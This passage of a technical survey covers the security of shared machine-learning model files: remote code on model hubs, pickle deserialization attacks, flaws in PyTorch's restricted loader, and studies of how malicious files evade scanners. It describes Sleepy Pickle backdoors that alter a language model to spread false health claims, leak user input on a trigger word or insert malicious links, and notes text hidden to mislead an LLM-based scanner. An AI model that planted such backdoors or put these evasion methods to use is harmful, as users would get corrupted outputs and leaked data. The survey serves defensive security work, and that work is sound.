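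The number of models that need remote code is probably lower. The researchers counted a repository if it had the tag `custom_code` or a file with a typical name, such as `tokenizer.py` or `__init__.py`, and didn't test whether the model would load without it. OpenCSG also copies repositories from other hubs, so the total may include some models twice. On the other hand, a count of repositories gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a model with millions of users. The paper's example of a repository with custom code is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025.

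The researchers then looked for problems in the code. They collected 128,487 Python files, traced which functions could run during loading, and kept the 67,009 files that contained them. They ran three tools that look for insecure programming (Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL) and one that searches for known patterns, including those of malware (YARA). These are the results for the 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with custom code:

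| Tool | Repositories flagged | Most common finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.7%) | `assert` statements (78% of findings) |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.6%) | Use of NumPy, a numerical library, in PyTorch code (42%) |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.2%) | Comparisons whose timing might reveal a secret (98%) |
| YARA | 2,562 (7.0%) | A file format for 3D models (83%) |

Most of these findings are not alarming. An `assert` statement is an ordinary way to test an assumption, and Bandit rates it low severity. Many of the CodeQL findings may be false alarms, because "token" means a secret credential in most software but a piece of text in a language model. The researchers say that the YARA matches are not clear evidence of malware. Semgrep's other findings are more serious, with 1,557 warnings about pickle and 494 uses of `eval`, a function that runs text as code.

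The tools also disagree. On OpenCSG, Bandit flagged 32% of repositories and CodeQL only 0.5%, so the percentages reflect each tool's rules as much as the code. None of the first three tools addresses the main danger of remote code, which is a malicious author. Such an author doesn't need the kind of weakness a careless one might leave for others to exploit, because the user has already agreed to run the whole file.

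### Should libraries keep remote code?

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 discussions about the trust option, most of them from GitHub. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately on which discussions were relevant (0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a senior colleague settled the differences. Some developers thought the option only let the library read descriptive data about the model, or confused it with pinning a revision. Others wouldn't use it because of company policy or a benchmark's rules, or couldn't because their hosting service blocked it. Many wanted the maintainers to add the model's code to the official library so that they wouldn't need the option.

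These complaints support removing remote code. Consent offers little protection if people don't understand what they are agreeing to, and the flaws above show how often libraries have run code even when users clearly refused it. Removal would affect under 2% of repositories, so most users would notice no difference.

The case for keeping the trust option is that new designs appear faster than libraries can adopt them. Hugging Face users created an average of 163 repositories with custom code per day in the busiest month, far more than maintainers could review by hand. OpenMMLab reviews every contribution, but it has only 16 repositories. Removing the option would also not stop developers from running custom code. Some developers in the discussions already copy files out of repositories by hand or patch the library to avoid the option, and code copied by hand runs with no trust check. Removing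 the option would not necessarily have prevented the kernel flaw either, because that flaw came from a separate feature.

On this evidence, a complete ban on remote code would probably do more harm than good, but the case for making remote code temporary is strong. A repository could carry its own code while a model's design is new, and users could switch to the official version once the library includes it. An organisation that runs a fixed set of established models has little reason to allow remote code. It can refuse the option everywhere and review any exception as it would a request to install new software.

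## Why can opening a model file run code, and can a restricted loader stop it?

Opening a model's weights can run an attacker's program if the weights are stored as a pickle, even when the user refuses all remote code. The trust check doesn't prevent this, because it looks for Python files and the attack is inside the weights file. PyTorch, the library behind most shared models, now has a restricted loader that stops the usual form of this attack, but researchers have found several flaws in the loader, and some popular libraries load files without it.

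### How Python reads a pickle file

Pickle can save almost any Python object. It can store a number or a list as plain data, but some objects need code to rebuild them. A class can therefore specify a function that restores its objects. Python writes the function's name and arguments into the file, and calls the function when it loads the file.

Python reads pickle files with a small virtual machine, which Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* traces one instruction at a time. The machine keeps its intermediate results on a stack, where it adds and removes items at the top. To rebuild a short list, it puts an empty list on the stack, adds the values above it, and then moves them into the list. At the `STOP` instruction, it returns whatever is on top.

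A call works in much the same way. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, describe an imaginary library whose tensors (arrays of numbers) are saved as the name of a file that holds the numbers. The function `read_weights_to_tensor` turns that file back into a tensor. In simplified form, the pickle machine would load one such tensor like this:

| Instruction | What the pickle machine does | Stack afterwards |
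|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL` | Imports `read_weights_to_tensor` | The function |
| Push a string | Adds the file name | The function, `"weights.bin"` |
| Make a tuple | Wraps the file name as a set of arguments | The function, `("weights.bin",)` |
| `REDUCE` | Removes both, calls the function and adds its result | The tensor |
| `STOP` | Returns the top item to the user's program | Empty |

The function runs at `REDUCE`, but the user's program receives nothing until `STOP`, so checking then whether the result is a proper tensor is too late to prevent the call. In an attack, the file names a different function, such as one that runs system commands, and the pickle machine calls it in the same way.

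A file that runs malicious code may still give the victim a working model. Trail of Bits took a file containing a small list and added a call that prints a greeting. When Python loaded the file, it printed the greeting and then returned the list unchanged.

The pickle machine has no conditions, loops or arithmetic, but a single call to a Python function that runs text as code gives an attacker all of these. Even the `GLOBAL` instruction can be dangerous on its own, because importing a Python module runs the code in it.

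### What a PyTorch checkpoint contains

A file's extension may not reveal that it contains a pickle. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) reports that PyTorch's own format extends pickle, as do Dill and Joblib, two other ways of saving Python objects.

A PyTorch checkpoint is a saved copy of a model, stored as a ZIP archive whose filename usually ends in `.pt` or `.pth`. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* lists its contents. The `data/` folder holds the weights as raw numbers, and two small entries record the byte order and a version number. The pickle, `data.pkl`, describes how to assemble the raw numbers into tensors and the tensors into a model. Nearly all of a large checkpoint is therefore plain data, but an attacker only needs to change the small pickle.

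PyTorch recommends saving a state dict, a dictionary that maps the name of each group of weights to its tensor. Developers can also save the whole model object, but then the pickle refers to the classes of its layers and anything else attached to it. A restricted loader can handle a state dict much more easily because rebuilding one takes only a few functions.

### How much pickle is still in use

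Kellas and colleagues measured Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month at ten points over about two years. In the last measurement, from March 2025, about 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained a pickle model. Users downloaded these repositories over 2.1 billion times a month.

That total overstates how often people opened a pickle file. About 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also had a safetensors copy, which Transformers prefers when available. The other 400 million or so were from repositories with only pickle models, so their users had no safer copy to choose. Those repositories included 29 of the 100 most downloaded, and downloads of pickle models were still rising.

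The count is almost two years old and may have changed a lot. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) still describes pickle as widely used but gives no comparable count.

Pickle also reappears in models that were first released without it. The original developers released Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of all three that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings.

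### Code that changes the model in memory

Most malicious pickles attack the computer that opens them. In June 2024, Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* described a technique called Sleepy Pickle, which attacks the model instead. The file contains a normal model and added instructions. When the user opens it, those instructions alter the model in memory by changing some of its weights or replacing the functions that handle its input and output.

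Trail of Bits demonstrated three attacks:

- The first changed a few weights in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, so that it claimed drinking bleach cures the flu. The added instructions made the file less than 0.1% larger and checked the computer's time zone before deciding whether to act.
- The second recorded what users typed into a model and revealed it to anyone who entered a secret word.
- The third added malicious links to a model's summaries of web pages.

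The attack changes the weights only in the running program, so the weights stored on disk still match the original model's. The instructions that alter them remain in the pickle, where an analyst could find them, so Trail of Bits' conclusion that the attack leaves no trace on disk is true only of the altered weights. The instructions also change the file's hash, so a user who has the genuine file's hash could detect the tampering before opening the file.

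According to Trail of Bits, a malicious pickle can corrupt another model loaded alongside it, so a pickled file of training settings could presumably alter weights that came from safetensors. Code can also tamper with a loaded model without pickle. In a laboratory test reported in *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used a Python module to rewrite a model's weights in GPU memory. Their company, Stealthium, sells a tool that links such changes to the code that made them.

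### PyTorch's restricted loader

A restricted loader reads the same files but blocks any function or class that is not on an approved list. PyTorch's version is the `weights_only` option of its loading function, `torch.load`. *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the PyTorch note that accompanied the original code, gives the first approved list: simple values such as numbers and text, a few kinds of list and dictionary, and PyTorch's own types for tensors and their storage. The restricted loader also can't import anything new while reading a file. If an attacker's pickle references a function that runs system commands, loading stops before the function is called.

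A restricted loader should also stop Sleepy Pickle, because the attack's added instructions need to run Python code. It doesn't stop an attacker from storing harmful weights directly in the file, because those are ordinary tensors.

PyTorch added its restricted loading option, `weights_only`, in version 1.13 but left it off by default. Since version 2.6 it has been on by default, unless the program supplies its own pickle module. With the option on, state dicts of ordinary tensors load as before, but whole models usually fail to load. For old checkpoints that contain a whole model, PyTorch's documentation recommends turning the option off.

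Kellas and colleagues measured how often the restriction would block models from loading, using the 1,500 most popular repositories that had only pickle models. They could trace the functions in 1,426 of them. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one file needed something not on PyTorch's list. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

When a load fails, the error message offers the user the choice of approving the missing function or class or turning the restriction off. Loading with the restriction off "will likely succeed", but the message includes a warning that this can run arbitrary code and is only for trusted sources. Approving the function or class is much safer, but the user has to judge whether something unfamiliar is harmless. PyTorch can list the unapproved names in a file without loading it, though the list may leave out types that the file creates during loading.

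Library developers sometimes turn off the restricted loader for all their users. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this because its models need functions that PyTorch doesn't approve. One of its models, which finds names in English text, has been downloaded over a million times. Kellas and colleagues had to read the model's operations and Flair's source code to confirm that the model was harmless, and few users would do that for every download.

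### Flaws in the restricted loader

In April 2025, GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) reported that a file could run an attacker's commands even with `weights_only=True` (CVE-2025-32434). The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

Zhou and Song (2025) explain in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* how they found the flaw. `torch.load` also accepted files in TorchScript, a format that stores a model as a program that can run without Python. They discovered several weaknesses in the TorchScript engine and combined them to run code. This looks like a skipped check, since the approved list limited what a pickle could call but not what a TorchScript program could do. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0.

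Other projects had relied on the option. After an earlier report of malicious models, the developers of the vLLM inference server had added `weights_only=True` to their loading calls. According to Corgea's *CVE-2025-24357*, that fix left users of PyTorch versions before 2.6.0 exposed.

The next flaw, CVE-2026-24747, required no forbidden function. *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (GitHub Advisory Database, January 2026) attributes it to two mistakes in the restricted loader. The loader let a file use the instruction for filling in a dictionary on objects that were not dictionaries, and it did not check that the declared size of a tensor's storage matched the data in the archive. Either mistake could make PyTorch read or write memory outside the proper area, which an attacker may be able to use to run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed both.

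*New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) describes the same kind of size mismatch, which was reported to PyTorch's security team on December 23, 2025. The team closed the report as out of scope on January 29, two days after GitHub published its advisory. Cherny presents the problem as still open in April and does not mention version 2.10.0. This is probably the flaw PyTorch had already fixed, because the descriptions are so similar, but nobody appears to have confirmed it.

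PyTorch had given itself some grounds to reject such reports in October 2025, when it added a warning to its documentation that `weights_only=True` does not prevent a file from crashing or overloading a program, and that memory corruption "might still be possible". A file can also load without error and produce a tensor that corrupts memory when the user's code processes it later.

Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* reports that researchers at the Black Hat Asia conference in 2026 presented an attack that uses a TorchScript file to reach a memory flaw despite `weights_only=True`, and that they demonstrated it on a live installation of OpenSearch, a search engine. Comparitech gives no version numbers, so it is unclear whether the attack affects current releases.

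Trail of Bits argued in 2024 that determined attackers can get around restricted loaders, and CVE-2025-32434 showed that this was true of every PyTorch release up to 2.5.1. But a restricted loader is still a considerable improvement if it forces attackers to corrupt memory instead of using an ordinary malicious pickle. Such a pickle only has to name a function, and it will work on almost any computer. A memory corruption attack usually has to suit a particular version of the software, and a failed attempt may just crash the program.

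### Libraries that load files without the restriction

The restriction only helps if a program uses it. PyTorch Image Models, a popular Hugging Face library for image recognition, had a flaw that let a malicious checkpoint file run code when the library read it. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) disclosed the flaw on July 30, 2026, almost six months after it was reported to the developers. Version 1.0.26 had already fixed it in March by making `weights_only=True` the default for all loading. PyTorch had made the same change in version 2.6, more than a year earlier, but its default does not protect users of a library that overrides it or runs on an older release.

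Smaller projects have had similar problems. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-31214* describes a script for shrinking checkpoints that called `torch.load` without setting `weights_only`. If the script only left the option out, current versions of PyTorch would still apply the restriction, so the danger would depend on the user's PyTorch version.

A flaw in GPT-SoVITS, a voice-imitation program, could be worse than one that requires an attacker to persuade someone to open a file. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-140281* (2026), published on November 30, the program deserializes data unsafely when it receives a request to change models, and an attacker can send that request without logging in. OffSeq lists a severity of 9.2 and no known attacks. It doesn't specify whether pickle is the cause.

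If a library switches the restriction off, operators can overrule the library by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1. PyTorch then applies the restriction to every `torch.load` call. Some models will fail to load, but operators will at least know which ones need a closer look. The setting can't protect a program that calls Python's pickle module directly.

### Building the approved list from a library's code

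PyTorch uses the same list of allowed functions and classes for every library, so it rejects harmless Flair models. PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, creates a separate list for each kind of model by analysing the source code of the library that loads it. A harmless file should only need the functions and classes that make up the expected model. Building that model doesn't involve running system commands, so an attacker's call to run them won't be on the list.

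PickleBall produces two lists, one of names that a file may import and a shorter one of functions it may also call. It starts with the model's class and keeps a queue of classes to examine:

1. If a class specifies its own function for rebuilding objects, PickleBall adds that function to both lists. It then queues the types of the function's arguments and of any other saved data.
2. Otherwise, it adds the class to the import list and queues the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes.

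Each class can enter the queue only once, so the process always ends. Suppose the imaginary library above has a class `Model` with one attribute, a tensor. `Model` has no special function for rebuilding it, so the class goes on the import list and the tensor class is added to the queue. The tensor class is rebuilt by `read_weights_to_tensor`, so that function goes on both lists. Its argument is plain text, which needs no approval, so the analysis ends there. A file that needs anything else violates the policy.

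The analysis doesn't need the program that trained the model, which developers rarely publish. It assumes that a reusable model will broadly match the class in the library. This isn't always true, because some developers attach extra information, such as training settings, after creating the model.

When PickleBall encounters an unapproved name, it inserts a stub, an empty placeholder, and continues loading. The model works normally unless something tries to call the stub or read from it, in which case PickleBall raises a security error. This allowed 12 Flair models to load even though their training information was outside the policy.

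### How well PickleBall works

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. The harmless models came from 16 libraries on Hugging Face. Of the malicious ones, 82 came from collections that earlier researchers had found on Hugging Face, and the team made the other two to get past scanners.

PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted loader each blocked all 84 malicious models. Both scanners tested let some through, with one missing 9 and the other 40. PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%) and gave the same results as ordinary pickle, while PyTorch's loader loaded 157 (62.3%).

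| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by PyTorch's restricted loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (speech) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

For most libraries, PickleBall made no difference to which models loaded. Its advantage came entirely from four libraries whose models PyTorch's loader always rejected. The overall percentages also depend heavily on the number of YOLO models in the sample, which account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Kellas and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to inconsistent names, where a file refers to `models.common.Conv` and the policy lists the same class as `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. Better handling of such names might fix many of the failures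 without changing the basic method.

The two MeloTTS models failed for a different reason. They loaded correctly, but when they ran, they opened a second pickle file that called something outside the policy. PickleBall was too strict here, but the failures show that a program may keep opening pickles after the first load has finished.

PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to create a policy, a step that is only necessary when the library changes. Enforcing the policy made loading about 2.6% slower on average than with a version of pickle written in Python. Python normally uses a faster version written in C, so the real slowdown could be larger.

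PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, but this is limited reassurance because they all relied on functions that have no place in a model, and none was designed to defeat PickleBall. A better-prepared attacker would look for ways to do harm with the functions that the policy allows. The policies leave some room for this because they approved at least 61 functions for calling, while the models from most of the libraries used only two. The import lists were looser still, with 767 to 1,816 names, of which the models used 3 to 63. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack built entirely from permitted functions but left open whether one is possible.

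PickleBall's guarantee also assumes that its analysis of the library's code is correct, and Python code is hard to analyse without running it. The team had to edit the source of five of the 16 libraries by hand, changing roughly 10 to 100 lines in each, and used PyTorch's own approved list for some classes. PickleBall doesn't protect against harmful weights or flaws in the trusted library, so it probably wouldn't stop a size mismatch like the one in CVE-2026-24747.

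At least one affected developer has since adopted a similar idea. In June 2026, Ultralytics, the company behind YOLO, added a safe loading mode that combines PyTorch's restriction with an automatically generated list of its own model classes. Ultralytics' *New Release* from August made the mode reliable when a server loads several models at once. The mode could solve the problem for the models that PickleBall handled worst, and Ultralytics can readily keep the list current because it knows when its classes change. But the June release left the mode off by default to avoid breaking existing programs.

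## How well do scanners catch malicious model files?

Restricted loaders reject some harmless models, so hubs and many users also rely on scanners. Scanners catch most files that call well-known dangerous functions, but researchers have repeatedly built malicious files that got past every scanner they tried. Scanners also flag many harmless files, and published false-alarm rates for a single scanner range from 0% to 100%.

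### How scanners work and where they run

Most scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them, collect the names of the functions and classes it imports, and compare those names with a list. ModelScan uses a list of forbidden names, while Fickling, made by Trail of Bits, uses a list of permitted names and flags everything else. PickleScan uses both lists and treats a name on neither as suspicious. Attacks can get through if they use functions missing from a forbidden list, while a permitted list causes false alarms when it omits harmless functions.

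Even a complete list of forbidden functions couldn't settle every case, because the same function can be harmless or dangerous. `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, can give an attacker access to a forbidden function, but YOLO image models use it harmlessly when they load. Some scanners therefore examine what a file does. Casey and colleagues' ModelTracer loads the file and records the requests it makes to the operating system. Loading the file runs any malicious code in it, so the scan needs an isolated machine, and the code may do nothing if it detects the test environment. Newer scanners simulate the file's instructions or use a classifier trained on labelled files.

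According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, every commit triggers a scan that can take a few minutes. A file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* says the hub displays each pickle file's imports and maintains its lists on a best-effort basis, but users remain responsible for checking files. Users can also run open-source scanners after downloading a file or just before loading it.

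Hugging Face's safety labels are hard to act on. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found 9,544 pickle models in 929 of them. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of these "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and had no valid result for the other 685. The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" models and found nothing malicious. If a third of scanned models are labelled "caution" and the "unsafe" label is often wrong, users will probably learn to ignore both.

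### When the scanner and the loader read a file differently

A scanner has to predict what the loader will do with a file, but it usually reads the file with different code, so the two may interpret it differently. Pickle has no official specification, and Python comes with two pickle loaders and a separate disassembler, `pickletools`, which lists a file's instructions without running them. *PickleFuzzer* reports that all known public pickle scanners rely on this disassembler. If the disassembler reports an error on a file that a loader accepts, the scanner may never reach the malicious part.

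PickleFuzzer looks for such differences by generating random pickle files and passing each one to all three programs. It compares whether they report errors and, for the two loaders, what they leave in memory. It found 14 differences, 13 of them within six minutes. Four of the 14 could hide malicious code from scanners. In one of these, the disassembler accepted fewer ways of writing a number than the loaders did. The paper lists three of the four as fixed, but a scanner benefits only if it runs on an updated version of Python. A researcher who spent 60 hours reading the code also found 14 differences, including four that PickleFuzzer had missed, so there may well be more.

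Attackers have used this kind of gap. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged, and called the technique nullifAI. Each file began with code that connected the victim's machine to the attacker's, followed by damaged data. Python ran the malicious code before it reached the damage and reported an error, but PickleScan checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. ReversingLabs confirmed this with two test files that differed by one byte. PickleScan flagged the intact file but only reported an error for the damaged one, although both files ran their code when loaded.

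ReversingLabs thinks the hub likely missed the two original models because their creator had packed them in the 7z format instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP format, so the damage may not have been the cause. The 7z format also prevented PyTorch's normal loading function from opening them, which fits the company's impression that the models were a trial of the method. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the report and changed PickleScan to detect threats in damaged files.

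JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three more PickleScan flaws that let malicious files through, each rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. GCVE's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025) attributes one to misleading file extensions, which made PickleScan misread an ordinary pickle. Another involved damaged archives, which PyTorch can still load because it ignores certain checksum errors, SC Media reported. The third arose because PickleScan compared module names exactly against its forbidden list, so forbidding a package did not cover the modules inside it, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-10157*. Version 0.0.31 fixed all three. A severity of 9.3 seems high for flaws that only hide an attack, since the victim still has to load the file and a restricted loader might stop it.

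### Overlooked loading routes and functions

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) systematically tested four scanners for such gaps: the open-source versions of PickleScan and ModelScan, Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan, and an online scanner from the security company Protect AI.

A library may have to decompress a file and open one or two archives before it reaches the pickle inside. A scanner that skips any of these steps won't find it. Researchers traced the code of five sets of libraries, including PyTorch, NumPy and Keras, and found 22 routes from a loading function to a pickle. They hid the same malicious call behind each route. All four scanners they tested missed it on 19 routes, and the best scanner handled the other three only partly. The researchers had chosen a call that scanners easily recognise, so the failures show that the scanners were not finding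 or reading the pickle.

The team also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error on a file that would still load. Seven of them worked against all four scanners. Six of the nine work because Python's standard ZIP library rejects some archives that PyTorch's own ZIP reader accepts.

The last search was for unfamiliar functions that can do the same things as forbidden ones. An analysis program traced which functions in Python's built-in libraries and three common packages pass their input to something dangerous, and a language model wrote and corrected test files for them. With some manual work, this produced 133 usable functions. Nearly all of them got past three of the scanners, and 89% got past Protect AI's.

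The 89% figure shows how much a forbidden list can omit, but it doesn't mean the scanner misses 89% of real attacks, because the researchers were looking for functions that such lists leave out. Trail of Bits reached a similar conclusion in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) after uploading a malicious test file to Hugging Face that no scanner there detected.

In response, Protect AI updated its scanner, and Keras closed one of the routes in version 3.9.0. The developers of TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models, said the route in their software was an intentional feature. NVIDIA fixed one route in its NeMo toolkit but postponed a decision on another for a year because it couldn't close that route "without rendering the application unusable". Scanners will therefore have to cover some of these routes for as long as the libraries support them.

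### A harmless-looking file on a compromised machine

*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes three attacks in which the pickle file depends on other Python code on the victim's machine. In the most evasive one, the victim installs a package that replaces a trusted Python class with a malicious version. The model file refers to the class by its usual name, so a scanner finds only a permitted import, but the loader calls the attacker's replacement. In another, the file calls code in an ordinary package that can run commands, and in theQthird it calls code in a Python file supplied with the model.

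The study inserted each attack into 1,000 popular models and tested them with five open-source tools, including PyTorch's restricted loader. It also tested 3,000 harmless models.

| Tool | Replaced class: detected out of 1,000 | Other two attacks: detected out of 2,000 | Harmless models flagged out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,834 |
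| PyTorch's restricted loader | 39 | 2,000 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 821 | 1,860 | 0 |

The paper's 63% evasion rate for the replaced-class attack is an average over the five tools (3,140 misses in 5,000 tests), and no single tool's rate was close to it. Fickling's perfect detection is less useful than it looks because it also flagged 94% of the harmless models.

The team tested the other five scanners, all on Hugging Face, by uploading only a few examples. None detected the replaced class, although the hub's version of PickleScan marked the other two attacks as suspicious. The paper also reports that the attacks evaded four hubs, but only Hugging Face scanned the files. OpenCSG's scanner didn't process the upload, and ModelScope and GitHub have no scanners for models.

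The replaced-class attack is less worrying than its evasion rate suggests. Someone who can persuade a victim to install a malicious package can usually run code through that package and has little need for a model file. The researchers argue that model repositories often list packages to install, but the researchers found such a list in only 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories. They propose checking whether trusted classes have been altered before relying on their names.

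A smaller test in the same paper may matter more to most users. The researchers ran the five tools on 57 malicious models built with the unfamiliar functions from *The Art of Hide and Seek*. Almost a year after that study appeared, PickleScan flagged seven of the models and ModelScan flagged none. PyTorch's restricted loader blocked all 57.

### Do newer scanners do better?

Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, trained classifiers to recognise malicious files by how often each kind of instruction occurs. If instruction i appears cᵢ times, the classifier receives its share of all the instructions in the file,

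fᵢ = cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ.

The method ignores function names and needs no list. The team collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, trained classifiers on some of the files and tested them on the rest. The best classifier caught 87.5% of the malicious files and passed 96.9% of the harmless ones.

The paper summarises this as an F1 score of 90.01%, against 7% to 63% for existing scanners. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged files that are malicious, with recall R, the share of malicious files that the scanner flags:

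F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The comparison between the classifier and existing scanners appears to be unfair. The classifier's reported 90.01% matches the average of its F1 scores for malicious and harmless files, whereas the existing scanners' scores count only malicious files. The classifier's percentages fit a test on 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, for which its F1 score on malicious files alone would be about 82%.

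The classifier did worse on files from another source. On the collection Kellas and colleagues assembled for PickleBall, it caught 93% of malicious files but flagged 39% of harmless ones. The paper reports an F1 of 81.22%, but those rates and the size of the collection imply an F1 below 60%. PickleScan scored 86.79% on the same files. The classifier did detect all nine malicious files that the team rebuilt from *The Art of Hide and Seek*, several of which other scanners couldn't open. The researchers did not establish how well it would perform against an attacker who changes the mix of instructions to evade it.

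DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, simulates loading a model. The model's own library opens the file and finds the pickle, so DITTO doesn't need separate code for each loading route. DITTO then intercepts the pickle and follows its instructions. It carries out routine steps, such as building a list, but replaces any import or call that isn't on PyTorch's approved list with a placeholder. The placeholder records what the call would have done and which earlier steps it depended on. DITTO discards records unrelated to these placeholders and gives the rest to a language model, which judges whether they are normal for rebuilding a model. For one malicious file, this filtering reduced 258 recorded steps to two, which were enough to show that the file ran attacker-supplied text as code.

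The team tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. It processed every file, caught all 92 malicious ones and flagged about seven of the harmless ones (0.7%). DITTO took 4.2 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 seconds for older scanners.

These are the best results of any scanner discussed here, but the test set put the older scanners at a disadvantage because it includes the 21 harmless models that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", the 685 for which Hugging Face had no result, and malicious files from earlier research on evading scanners. DITTO's accuracy also depends on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 malicious files, mostly simple demonstrations that did no damage, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it classified every file correctly. An attacker might hide text in a file to mislead the language model, a risk the team has examined only in preliminary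 tests. DITTO assumes that the user's machine is not compromised, so it would probably miss the replaced-class attack.

### When a scanner gives no answer

A scanner's error rate can be misleadingly low if it leaves out files the scanner couldn't process. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) counts these files separately. The team built 170 test files and sorted them into 145 families, keeping near-identical copies together so that a renamed file didn't count twice. Seventy families were malicious, 65 were harmless, and ten were damaged files that the team left unlabelled.

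| Scanner | Malicious families: flagged | Malicious families: no decision | Harmless families: flagged | Harmless families: no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 22 | 48 | 0 | 20 |
| ModelAudit | 70 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Fickling | 60 | 10 | 50 | 15 |

Every verdict ModelScan returned was correct, for an F1 score of 100%, but it returned no verdict on 48 of the 70 malicious families. A company that loads every file its scanner doesn't flag would load all 48. If the company instead loads only files that the scanner has passed, ModelScan blocks all 70 malicious families and 20 of the 65 harmless ones. ModelAudit flagged 60 of the harmless families, so on these files ModelScan would be the better choice under this policy, even though it failed most often.

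Adding other scanners to ModelAudit didn't improve the results. ModelAudit already caught every malicious family, and blocking every file that any scanner flags still blocks all the safe files ModelAudit flags by mistake.

The team made these files for the test, so the proportions may not hold for real models. In the DITTO test, which used mostly real models, ModelScan failed to process 21% of files. It also passed seven malicious files as clean, and rejecting files it couldn't process would not have stopped those seven.

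### Why the error rates can't be compared

The false-alarm rates below are for the same three scanners, though not always the same versions. When a study reports unfinished scans separately, the rate covers only files the scanner classified.

| Study and harmless files | PickleScan | ModelScan | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pradhan and colleagues: 3,000 popular models | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Ohayon and colleagues: their own 648 files | 100% | 100% | 14% |
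| Ohayon and colleagues: 255 files from PickleBall | 7% | 100% | 43% |
| Qin and colleagues: 959 files | 29% | 5% | 99.5% |
| Lan and colleagues: 65 constructed families | Not tested | 0% | 100% |

Part of the variation comes from how researchers chose the files. Pradhan and colleagues kept only models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged as unsafe, so PickleScan was bound to do well. Qin and colleagues deliberately included files that the hub had wrongly flagged.

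The studies also define detection differently. Ohayon and colleagues counted any issue that ModelScan reported as a detection. Pradhan and colleagues also counted it as a detection when the hub's version of PickleScan marked an import as suspicious, but Liu and colleagues counted the scanner as bypassed if it only listed an unfamiliar import for the user to judge. Qin and colleagues call their test set PickleBench, as do Pradhan and colleagues, but the two sets contain different files.

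### What a clean scan justifies

A clean scan lowers the chance that a file is malicious, but by how much depends on the attacker. Let p be the chance before the scan, m the share of malicious files that the scanner misses, and f its false-alarm rate. After a clean result, the chance is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

Suppose one file in 1,000 is malicious. In the DITTO test, ModelScan missed 8.4% of malicious files and flagged 4.9% of clean ones. At those rates, a file that passes the scan has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being malicious. If the attacker uses functions that get past the scanner 89% of the time, and the false-alarm rate stays the same, the chance is still about 1 in 1,070. A clean scan is therefore fairly good evidence against a copied, well-known attack, but almost no evidence against an attack by someone who first tested the file on the same scanner.

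A scan result also applies only to the bytes the scanner read. A user who loads the model by branch name may get a commit that the hub hasn't finished scanning, as could happen in the Diffusers race. They can avoid this by downloading the model once, scanning the local copy and loading that same copy, provided nothing can change it in between. The scan has to cover every file the program will open, including any pickle it reads after the first load.

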